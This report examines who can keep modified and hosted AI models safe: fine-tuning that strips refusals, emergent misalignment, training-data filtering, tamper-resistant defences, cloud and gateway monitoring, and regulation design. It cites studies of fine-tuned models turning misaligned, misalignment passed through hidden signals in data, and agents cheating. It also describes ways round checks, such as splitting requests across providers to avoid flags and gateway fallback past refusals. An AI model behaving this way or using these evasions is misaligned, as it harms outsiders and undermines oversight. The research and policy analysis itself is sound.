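Newer models have the same weakness. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%. But the share of requests it refused in a test of harmful behaviour fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, so it failed to refuse more than three times as many. A builder that tested only the medical answers would have missed the drop in refusals.

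*Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with copies whose weights had changed at random by the same amount. Fine-tuning raised the measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14 points, while the random changes had no detectable effect, so the size of the weight change alone doesn't explain the damage. The damage can also occur when fine-tuning succeeds. Training a model to summarise news made it better at summarising but still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points.

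The effect of modification on safety varies a lot. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested versions of Llama-3.2-1B that other people had published on Hugging Face. On average, these versions scored 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's own chat version. The drop is about 3.1 points if the average excludes Meta's raw model, which came before the chat training. One version was 6.2 points safer than Meta's, while another, trained on a content-safety dataset, was 14.2 points less safe. Versions of another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average drop in safety.

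These figures may understate the loss. Han and Takahashi gave every model written instructions to refuse unsafe requests, and a real product might not include such instructions. With the instructions, even a version whose maker had deliberately removed refusals scored only 1.9 points below Meta's.

Careful fine-tuning may avoid making a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made one family of models, UltraMedical, safer and three others less safe.

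### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o on programs with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by recommending violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity.

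*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the same insecure code had little effect when the researchers presented it as teaching material. So the model may be learning to act like someone who would write such code for an unsuspecting user, as well as learning the code itself.

Studies of models' internal workings support this explanation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of activity inside OpenAI's models that correspond to badly behaved characters, with a toxic one controlling the effect most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted similar patterns directly in open-weight models. This made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned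 models almost to normal. The researchers traced the patterns to web texts about villains and domination. If they are right, the model learns these characters in its original training, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to act like them.

Estimates of how often further training makes models misaligned differ widely. In one experiment with nine open models, training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from zero to about 41%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training earlier usually prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of the model's performance on the intended task.

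Domingues and colleagues made a broader comparison, training eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, with 3,202 test items. They left out any item on the same subject as the training. Their score divides the rise in bad behaviour by the largest rise possible. For example, if a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterwards, the rate has risen 17 points out of a possible 40, which gives a score of about 0.43. The table shows four of the models.

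| Model | Average over the eight behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Training on the same questions with good answers caused almost no change, so the bad answers were responsible. But part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability, and Qwen3.8 may look immune only because the fine-tuning method adjusted fewer parts of it. The results also come from only one training run per combination.

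The choice of test questions probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. On the eight questions most researchers use, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, yet their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. A coding company could easily train on insecure programs without knowing it, though rarely on as large a share as in these experiments, and the usual eight questions might not reveal the effect.

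### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Fine-tuning can remove a refusal quickly, but it takes much longer to teach a model a subject missing from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model maker could therefore protect open-weight models by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. Their strict filter removed every document with at least two terms linked to the subject, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small AI model to put some of the harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

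The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the original training could withstand. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

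Filtering therefore keeps working after people download the weights, but only the model maker can do it, and only before the main training starts. It also limits only what the model learns in training, so the filtered models could still use a dangerous document if a search tool supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could also read the document without the model's help. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped, but no combination they tried withstood both further training and supplied documents.

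The evidence on filtering comes from small models and from multiple-choice questions that only approximate the knowledge needed for a weapon. Filtering is a poor fit for many other harms. A chatbot's bad response to a suicidal user doesn't come from a fact that the maker could have left out of the training data, and the skills needed to attack computers overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

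The maker of a closed model could also leave dangerous biology out of the model and let trusted researchers look it up in a separate database, so that the omission would hinder a vaccine laboratory less. The maker of a downloaded model can't control access this way, because anyone can connect the model to whatever documents they like.

### Training that resists later change

A model maker can also try to make refusals hard to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 such defences. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Others aim to make it lose its general abilities if someone trains it to be harmful. In either case, the maker acts once, before release, while a person who has downloaded the model can keep changing it indefinitely.

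The researchers tested six of the defences in 72 runs of harmful training on four open-weight models. Every run left the model more harmful than before, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were partial successes. One defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and in several runs the model also lost general ability. But in most cases the defences only delayed the harm.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *TamperBench* with 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences of this kind. They tried nine kinds of modification on each model and counted only results where the model's score on a general test fell by no more than a tenth. All 21 models still scored above 0.74 on the same harmfulness scale. One defence lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

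These defences may be more useful against accidents than attacks, because a builder that wants a better medical assistant has no reason to keep training until the safeguards fail. After harmless training, one defended model had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the same model without the defence.

Model makers rarely publish hostile fine-tuning tests of their own releases. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose maker reported doing such a test before release.

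### Checks on a fine-tuning service

A model maker that runs a fine-tuning service trains the model on its own computers with the customer's data. It can inspect the data, add safety examples, test the result and refuse to run it. It can't do any of this when someone downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model themselves.

Inspecting the data isn't enough. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety, and a filter for toxic text would not flag those examples. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that any check that judges examples one at a time can miss a harmful dataset, because each example in it can be innocent.

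Training data can even pass on bad behaviour in a form that no human reader would recognise. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

Checking the model itself avoids some of these problems. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes an AI agent that reads the training data, questions the model before and after fine-tuning, and rates the risk. The service can also intervene during training. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), mixing in carefully chosen safety examples reduced emergent misalignment while the model still learned the customer's task.

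Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's fine-tuning service got better at preserving safety. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe after training on harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reported that GPT-4o-mini was on average slightly safer after training on Alpaca, one of the datasets that Qi and colleagues had used. The researchers could see from the service's log that OpenAI had run a safety evaluation, but they couldn't see what else it had done. Their results also varied considerably between runs.

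But OpenAI is now closing this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Other model makers have offered fine-tuning too, but builders will have fewer places to customise a leading model under its maker's supervision. Some will probably download an open-weight model instead, as Harvey and Cursor did.

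### Testing the modified model

A company that modifies a model can test it again wherever the weights are stored. Retesting is the main defence left to a builder who has downloaded a model, and it happens only if the builder is willing to do it.

If the tests find a problem, the builder may be able to repair it with little effort. One method in *SafeTune* moved the clinical assistant's weights part of the way back towards the original in less than five seconds. This recovered much of the lost refusal rate while barely lowering the medical score. Han and Takahashi added a small patch made from Meta's chat model to the modified versions, raising their safety by 8.5 points on average, more than they had lost. But a cruder method, applied at full strength, left the clinical assistant refusing only 13.5% of harmful requests and cut its medical score to 20.7%, so the builder has to test again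 after the repair.

A model can also pass the tests and still be unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to repair a misaligned model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) casts doubt on such repairs. It reports that GPT-4o, trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when the instructions resembled those a coding product sends with every request, the model still misbehaved on two of the eight questions.

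These measurements are fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models had seemed to recover almost at once largely because the example answers differed in length. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the benchmark and the system that grades the answers. In Han and Takahashi's audit, all three AI judges agreed on only about 22% of answers. If a rule required builders to retest their models but didn't specify the tests, a builder could choose tests its model would pass.

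Nobody appears to have counted how many modified models their makers retest. The closest evidence is Han and Takahashi's study of documentation. They collected 2,688 modified versions of four small models from Hugging Face and used an AI model to read the descriptions that mentioned fine-tuning or safety. Only 147 versions, about 5%, had descriptions that covered safety measures or aims. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 324 of 3,353, or about 10%.

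The true rate of testing could be higher or lower. Some companies test without publishing the results, and many of these versions are probably hobby projects with few users. But a description can mention safety without reporting a test, and the count may include versions that advertise the removal of refusals. A builder that tests its model has good reason to mention it, so retesting is probably uncommon among public versions. Commercial builders that keep their models private may behave differently.

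Descriptions that do mention safety are often vague. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety information for 75% and an acceptable-use policy for 21%. Within this group, models with more downloads did not have noticeably fuller documentation. The safety information was often a general warning with no test method or observed failures, which would be little help to a builder deciding what to retest.

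### What the first maker can still do

The first maker's remaining power depends on how the builder gets access to the model.

| Builder's access | What the maker can see | What it can stop | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions through the API | Requests and answers, within its promises on privacy | A request, a customer or the whole model | The model, for all customers at once |
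| Fine-tuning on the maker's service | The training data and the modified model as well | A training job or the modified model as well | The modified model, by retraining or replacing it |
| Downloaded weights | Only what the builder reveals | Almost nothing, apart from legal action under the licence | Only its own later versions, which builders can ignore |

A builder that only writes instructions doesn't change the model's weights, so the safety training survives. The product can still behave badly. For example, one added sentence made many more of Vaid's agents cheat. But if the maker makes the model more resistant to such instructions, every product that uses the model benefits.

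Fixes take longer to reach users on a fine-tuning service, because an improvement to the original model doesn't automatically carry over to customers' versions. The maker can still withdraw a version that it can't fix. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to act faster for safety reasons. It scheduled the shutdown of GPT-3.5 Turbo, including customers' tuned versions, for autumn 2026. Meta, by contrast, can't retire the copies of Llama 2 that people downloaded in 2023.

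Chae and colleagues note that makers of open-weight models often lack practical ways to detect or correct what others do with them. Licences are little help, since 61% of 500 popular models had permissive ones that put almost no limits on use.

As more builders adapt downloaded models, they gain leverage over refusals, honesty and other behaviour, because only they can test and repair the version their users get. Large builders such as Harvey can probably afford this work. But they still have little incentive to test for harm to outsiders, because a hospital, for example, might never find out that its clinical assistant would now explain how to make illegal drugs if asked.

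For dangerous knowledge, leverage moves back to the model maker's decisions before release. Had Meta filtered Llama-3.1-8B's training data, the filtering would have affected all 3,353 versions that Han and Takahashi found. Retesting those versions would depend on thousands of people and companies, many of them hard for a regulator to identify.

The decision whether to release the weights matters most for abilities that a maker can't easily filter out. OpenAI can still restrict Astra, which it rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, one with similar abilities could be ready around January 2027. Its maker could sell access to it before releasing the weights, while other companies fix the flaws it finds in their software. Once the weights are public, no defence tested so far would reliably stop others from removing the model's refusals.

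## Can clouds, hosts and gateways do the overseeing?

Once a model's weights are public, the company whose computers run the model may be the only one, apart from the builder, that can stop a harmful use. Thousands of builders reach their models through the same few clouds, model libraries and gateways. Williams and colleagues doubt that one set of rules could suit so many different builders. A regulator could supervise the few intermediaries much more easily, but an intermediary can act only on what it knows about its customers and their requests.

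### Who can read a request

Amazon's cloud, AWS, rents out many companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS staff normally can't see what customers send, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions that depend on the model. With OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps requests for up to 30 days if its software flags them as suspicious. With Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all requests for up to 30 days, except those from customers with a temporary exemption, and its staff may read the flagged ones. AWS doesn't share the stored requests with the models' makers, so Amazon carries out Anthropic's 30-day retention rule on Bedrock.

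On Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, oversight depends on who made the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, and OpenAI can't see the requests. Microsoft filters requests as they arrive and looks for repeated signs of abuse. When it finds them, an AI system may review a sample, and Microsoft employees may then read it. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to switch off data storage and human review, though automated review may continue.

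Anthropic, by contrast, operates Claude on Foundry and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that flagged content can leave Microsoft's cloud for review by Anthropic's safety staff. Microsoft handles the customer's identity and billing, so information about who the customer is and what it asked for is split between the two companies.

Gateways store less. Unless a customer opts in, OpenRouter keeps prompts and answers only if it suspects child sexual abuse material or if the customer uses certain models with special safety rules. It also keeps details such as the number of tokens in each request. OpenRouter could therefore see that an account had sent 40,000 requests overnight, but it usually couldn't read them later. The company that runs the model applies its own retention rules.

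A model library such as Hugging Face, which holds over 2 million models, can oversee the files it hosts. It can't oversee conversations with downloaded models, because people can use those without sending it any requests. Its *Terms of Service* also let a company keep a model private, which hides it from outside testers. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, reports that Hugging Face can remove content or close accounts at its discretion. But users get permanent rights to anything that others upload publicly, so removing a model only stops new downloads.

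| Service | Who may read requests | What it keeps by default |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | AWS staff, for flagged Fable requests and suspected child abuse images | Depends on the model: nothing, flagged requests or all requests |
| Microsoft Foundry, OpenAI's models | Microsoft staff, after an automatic flag | Samples of suspected abuse |
| Microsoft Foundry, Claude | Anthropic staff, after an automatic flag | All requests to the strongest models, unless the customer is exempt |
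| OpenRouter | Reviewers, for suspected child abuse material | Token counts and similar details |
| Hugging Face, downloaded models | Nobody at Hugging Face | The model files |

All four companies can suspend a customer. AWS may first ask for an explanation by email, and Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain unless the abuse is severe or recurring. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) allows suspension without notice. It also bans false identities, though this is a much weaker safeguard than verifying who customers are.

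Hosts can monitor modified models too. AWS applies automated abuse detection to customised versions of its own Nova models and can suspend customers who don't respond to its questions, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

Child sexual abuse material is the one kind of incident that both AWS and OpenRouter describe reporting to an outside body, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Even these reports help only if they contain enough detail. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* describes a large number of reports from Amazon that investigators couldn't act on because they lacked details of where the material came from, which Amazon said it couldn't provide.

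A host may also fail to check what it can see. A July letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited tests by the watchdog AI Forensics of nine highly ranked image-editing apps on Hugging Face. Seven of them readily undressed a photo of a clothed woman. The apps ran in a web browser on Hugging Face's own platform, so its staff could have run the same test. According to *Hugging Face*, by Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, a partner company scans uploaded models for malicious code. Those scans protect people who download models, but not people whose photos are altered with them.

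### Regulating through the cloud

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud providers formal duties in AI regulation, much as governments require banks to look for money laundering and airlines to verify passengers. Providers would protect the models on their computers from theft, record who uses large amounts of computing, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who break the rules. In many cases, they would keep the records themselves and hand them over only when the law required it.

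A cloud provider could do much of this without reading its customers' data. It already records how many processors each customer uses and for how long, so that it can bill them. Heim and colleagues think that such technical data would probably also show whether the processors are training a model or running one. The provider can then calculate the total amount of computing. For example, 10,000 processors that each perform 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which a regulator could compare with a legal threshold.

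But without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud provider can't tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

The proposal fits the risks of unreleased research models well. For instance, a cloud provider could check that OpenAI's training runs had stopped during its pauses in 2026. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to companies that own their data centres, so that Google couldn't avoid them by being its own customer. But a company reporting on itself is a weaker check than an outside supplier, and outside suppliers have conflicts of interest too. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic and rents it computers, so it would lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off.

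Most application builders rent finished models, though, and Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell finished models from their definition of a compute provider. They thought the same roles might still be useful for those services.

### Watching use instead of training

The customers Heim and colleagues had in mind run workloads that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. A harmful use can cost far less. An agent that wrote two million tokens on Claude Fable 5.1 would cost $100 at list price, whether it was attacking a hospital or drafting contracts. To tell harmful uses from legitimate ones, a cloud provider has to look at what the customer is asking for.

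This weakens one of the proposal's answers on privacy. Heim and colleagues expected few conflicts with privacy law because their records would describe companies, and laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect information about individuals. But a hospital's requests to a model contain a lot of personal information.

Some of the conflict may be avoidable. OpenAI is developing a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software compares a customer's related requests and reports to OpenAI only the type and severity of any suspected misuse. The customer receives the full alert and can show OpenAI the content to appeal. OpenAI's Aleah Houze, in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, when each question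 looks ordinary alone.

A person can defeat this kind of comparison by splitting requests among providers. Suppose each cloud flags an account after 20 suspicious requests in a month. Someone who sends 15 to each of four clouds can make 60 without being flagged. AWS's promise not to share stored requests with model makers protects customers' privacy, but it prevents Anthropic from comparing those requests with ones that arrive through its own API.

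Gateways are well placed to see the whole pattern of an account's requests, because the requests all pass through them on the way to different providers. But OpenRouter's policy is to store almost nothing, so it can only judge requests as they arrive. OpenRouter may get better at identifying the builders who are its customers, because Mozilla notes that Stripe agreed to buy it in August 2026, and Stripe, as a payments company, already has to check who many of its business customers are. OpenRouter would still not know who the builders' users are.

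Foreign hosts are another gap. Heim and colleagues warn that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Using a model abroad is much easier than training one there. A company training a leading model abroad has to find tens of thousands of processors there, but a builder can switch to a foreign copy of Kimi K3 by changing a web address.

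Some models don't need a cloud. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index of ability, and the best that runs on one graphics processor scores 23 points below. A criminal can buy the hardware for either, so oversight through clouds works best for the strongest models and for misuse on a very large scale, such as a scam that sends millions of messages. It can do little about one person using an image editor at home, and models that fit on one machine will keep getting more capable.

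### Four hours and 38 minutes

Withdrawing a model is the strongest action a supplier can take, and the US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how fast it can work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. The developer Simon Willison had a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute, and his *13th June 2026* (2026) records that his access ended at 9:59 pm.

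The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity-security company SecureAuth, says in Willing's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* (2026) that a complete shutdown was the only way to comply "because we don't actually know who's using a model". He expects AI companies to start checking their customers as banks do. His company could profit from such checks, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, also advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

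Checking identities makes it possible to limit a model to certain users instead of shutting it down. According to MeriTalk, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more powerful model covered by the order, to selected organisations on 27 June, four days before Fable 5 returned for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

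Finding the customers who misuse a model takes longer than switching the model off. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Withdrawing a model quickly does little if customers can get the same ability from a rival. Anthropic argued that the flaw behind the order only let people find minor software bugs, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If so, attackers could still find those bugs after the withdrawal. Willison's error message listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the recommended alternative, which is sensible if that model lacks the ability that caused the concern.

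Gateways can automatically switch to another model when one refuses a request. When Fable 5 returned with stricter safety filters, Vercel expected them to block some routine programming work. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised customers to list other models for the gateway to try whenever Anthropic refused a request. The example used two of Anthropic's own models, but a customer could presumably list a more permissive one from another company. Automatic switching helps criminals as much as it helps programmers whose harmless requests were blocked. A gateway could reduce this problem by not forwarding requests that were refused because of a risk of serious harm, but the model maker would have to tell it the reason for each refusal.

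### Safety grounds and commercial grounds

Suppliers also cut customers off to protect their business, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor after SpaceX bought it. A useful test is whether the supplier would also cut off a customer that posed the same danger but wasn't a rival.

Some decisions rest on both kinds of reason. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by firms from countries such as China. It cited the risks that Claude would end up serving foreign militaries and that these companies would use it to build competing models. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so most of the excluded companies had a close substitute.

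OpenRouter's enterprise terms don't separate safety grounds for suspension from commercial ones. Breaking any of a model maker's terms can lead to suspension, and each maker "retains sole control over access" to its model. Model makers' terms typically forbid using the model to develop a competing one, as well as using it for crime. If governments required clouds and gateways to enforce those terms, these companies would have to enforce commercial restrictions along with safety rules. A duty limited to listed harms, with a recorded reason for each suspension and a right of appeal, would avoid most of this problem.

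### What large customers ask for

Anthropic's largest customers led it to change its monitoring within about three months of Fable 5's release. Anthropic says it designed the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These customers generally accepted that automated monitoring was useful, but they wanted to store the records themselves, hold the encryption keys and have their own staff investigate the alerts.

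This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, for example because someone has stolen an employee's password or an agent has exceeded its task. It works poorly when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then receives the alert. Banks are unlikely attackers, and only eligible customers can use the system. OpenAI's version handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal, which it can use to decide whether to suspend the customer.

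Customers without that bargaining power could still refuse to buy. A consultant quoted by InfoQ said a big Dutch bank didn't allow Claude through Foundry because of where the data could go. Microsoft, which sells Claude to others, effectively restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rules, according to Willing. Those rules let Anthropic keep flagged material for up to two years. In all these cases, the buyers were protecting their own secrets rather than protecting outsiders.

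Model makers' rules sometimes limit how cloud customers can use a model. AWS's public-sector blog tells customers to check, before they start building, whether the model's maker allows their intended use. Some makers restrict predictive policing or facial recognition, and customers need the maker's approval for an exception to certain restrictions.

### Insurers and payment companies

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions too.

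When an insurer excludes AI, a builder or deployer has to pay for its own mistakes, so it has a reason to be careful if it has assets to lose. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect the product. Insurance tied to an audit is more promising. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, created a standard for AI agents and links cover to an audit against it. If a builder has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. An audit that halves the chance cuts that cost by $25,000, so the insurer can offer a discount to builders that pass. This saving includes only harm that someone can successfully claim for, which depends on liability law.

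In May 2025, payment companies pressured Civitai, a library of image models, into announcing a ban on models of real people. 404 Media found that users had organised to download the models before Civitai removed them and upload them to Hugging Face, which ended up with about 5,000. Payment companies have less influence over Hugging Face, because anyone can download its public models without paying.

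## Should regulators aim at model makers, application builders or both?

Model makers and application builders can both make a product safer, and each can leave some of that work to the other. A rule for one therefore changes what both do. In one mathematical model, a mild safety rule for builders makes the finished product less safe than no rule. Most rules for advanced AI bind model makers, which leaves gaps when builders train or adapt their own models.

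### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety and a regulator to their earlier bargaining game between a model maker and a specialist builder. The new game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the model maker, the builder or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
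3. The model maker decides how safe to make the model, or drops out.
4. The builder decides how much safety to add, or drops out.
5. The companies share the revenue from the finished product. If either dropped out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies can improve, and revenue equals the safety of the finished product. The model maker pays b² to build a model with safety b, and the application builder pays x² to add x.

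Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation. The builder gains 0.5 from each extra unit of safety. When it has contributed x, an extra unit costs it 2x, so it stops at x = 0.25. The model maker faces the same calculation and also contributes 0.25. The product's safety level is therefore 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires builders' products to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below their current 0.50. The model maker knows that the builder must reach 0.49 however little the model maker contributes. If it contributes nothing, the builder collects 0.245 in revenue and spends 0.240 on safety, so the builder can just stay in business. The model maker saves its entire safety budget and earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875. Final safety falls to 0.49.

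A lower minimum can do more damage. With an equal split, the model maker does best by contributing nothing when the minimum for builders is between 0.375 and 0.50. The table shows the results for several rules.

| Minimum for model maker | Minimum for builder | Model maker's contribution | Final safety | Model maker earns | Builder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
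| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, the companies can also change how they split the revenue. They choose the split that maximizes their combined earnings, which gives the model maker about 88%. The model maker then contributes 0.245, almost as much as before, but final safety is still 0.49 and the builder earns nothing.

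Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the model maker and the application builder each get a share of the revenue, some weak safety minimum for builders will backfire. A minimum can't backfire if it is at least as high as the safety level the companies would reach without regulation.

The strong rules in the last two rows of the table both double the final level of safety, but the rule for builders alone takes away all their profit. With minimums for both companies, each earns more than it would without regulation. The companies couldn't get this result by promising each other to do more for safety, because the builder moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

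Setting the right minimum is harder when one model serves many fields. In another of the paper's examples, a model maker supplies three builders in different fields, and the companies can invest in performance as well as safety. A minimum of 1.2 for the builders alone lowered safety in two of the three fields and lowered total safety across all three. A minimum of 0.8 for the model maker alone raised safety slightly in every field. Applying both minimums kept that gain, made the least safe product safer and avoided the drop in safety caused by the builders-only minimum.

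The effect is smaller when builders keep more of the revenue. If the model maker gets 20% in the simple game, a rule for builders backfires only between 0.45 and 0.50, and safety falls by at most 10%, compared with 25% under an equal split. A model maker that earns little from a product contributes little to its safety, so it has less to withdraw. If profit shifts to application builders, weak rules for them would therefore be less likely to do harm.

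### Would this happen with real companies?

Nobody has measured this effect in the AI industry, and some of the game's assumptions fit it poorly. For example, the game assumes that the builder can always make up for whatever the model maker leaves out. A builder may be able to filter out rude answers, but it can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from a model it rents. If builders couldn't meet the minimum with a poor model, its maker would have to improve it or lose them as customers.

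The game also assumes that customers pay for safety, but real customers pay almost nothing extra to protect outsiders. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company in the game would invest in it without a rule, so even a weak rule couldn't make things worse. Weak rules therefore mainly risk reducing reliability, which the market already supplies fairly well. In practice, though, model makers do some work to protect outsiders out of conviction or fear of bad publicity, and a weak rule for builders might give them an excuse to do less.

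Competition would limit the effect too. The game has one model maker, but a real builder with a safety duty can switch to a rival's model that needs less extra work. The theorem also doesn't cover builders that download a free model, because the model's maker gets no share of the revenue, or builders that train their own model, because they pay for all the safety work themselves.

The game is too optimistic in other ways. It assumes that penalties are severe enough to make every builder obey. If the model maker stopped contributing and a builder ignored the minimum, the builder would still add 0.25 for its own reasons, and the product would be half as safe as it was without regulation. The game also assumes that builders can only add safety, but real builders often weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. A rule requiring builders to test and repair their modified models would prevent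 that damage.

The game is a good argument against replacing model makers' duties with light duties for builders, but a weak one against adding duties for builders while keeping model makers' existing duties.

### Duties for those who modify models

If regulators impose duties on builders, they have to decide which of the many thousands to include. Williams and colleagues consider duties for anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building a harness around it. Placing duties directly on these builders would let a regulator stop a dangerous modification without relying on the original model maker. Well-meaning builders would also know what they have to do. Even a simple duty to register would help regulators learn who these builders are.

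The arguments against direct duties are mostly practical. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, which might leave the market or ignore the rules in the hope that nobody will check. Regulators would need far more staff. If every builder had to write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use), there might be too few experts to write and review them. A builder may also know too little about the original model to judge the risk. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification had caused harm, though they acknowledge that such a link is hard to prove.

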